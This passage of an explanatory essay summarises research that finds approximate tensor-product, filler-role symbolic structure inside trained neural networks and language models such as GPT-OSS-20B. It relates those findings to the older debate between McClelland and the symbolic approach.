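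A more direct test is to look for symbols inside a trained network. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, started from the problem of word order. If a network represented a sentence by adding up a list of numbers for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. In 1990 Paul Smolensky, who is also one of the paper's authors, had proposed a solution. Each word, or filler, *f* combines with a role *r*, such as subject or object, and the network adds up the combinations:

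representation = W(Σ *f_i* ⊗ *r_i*) + b.

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and W and b rescale and shift the result. In a simple version, the letters A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then CA is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and AC is (1, 3).

The researchers fitted this formula to the internal activity of a trained network, then replaced that activity with the formula's output and checked whether the network behaved the same way. Behavior stayed largely the same, both in small networks that manipulated lists and in seven language models. They studied one of these models, GPT-OSS-20B, most closely, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and English. They could also edit its representations. After "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they could move *clever* from the subject to the object, and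 the model continued as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Such edits worked about 90% of the time on average.

A formula with enough adjustable numbers might have stored each pair of word and role separately. To rule this out, the researchers fitted the formula without some pairs, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on them. If the network had no systematic way of combining letters with positions, the formula could only guess the arrangement of three unfamiliar pairs, and would be right one time in six. The formula did clearly better than guessing for almost all the networks, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

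These results count against the strongest statement in the 2010 reply, that the structures in symbolic models have "no real basis in the actual processes" behind cognition. Roles and fillers have such a basis in these networks, and changing them changes what the network does. But the results favour McClelland and colleagues on how such structure arises, because the networks started with no symbols. McCoy and colleagues add that symbolic structure may emerge only from data that symbolic systems produced, and that a learner with no more data than a child might need a predisposition towards it.

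The structure is also only approximate, as McClelland would expect. The researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's activity at the full stop. This network was right 71% of the time with the real activity and 96% of the time with the formula's tidier version, which it had never seen in training. It had apparently learned to rely on a symbolic pattern that the real activity follows imperfectly. The imperfections could be noise or could help GPT-OSS with the parts of language that do not divide neatly into units.

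Smolensky had worked out how to design a network that could represent structure. McCoy and colleagues found this pattern by looking for his design in networks that nobody had built that way, so a top-down idea led them to a mechanism that the networks had learned from the bottom up.
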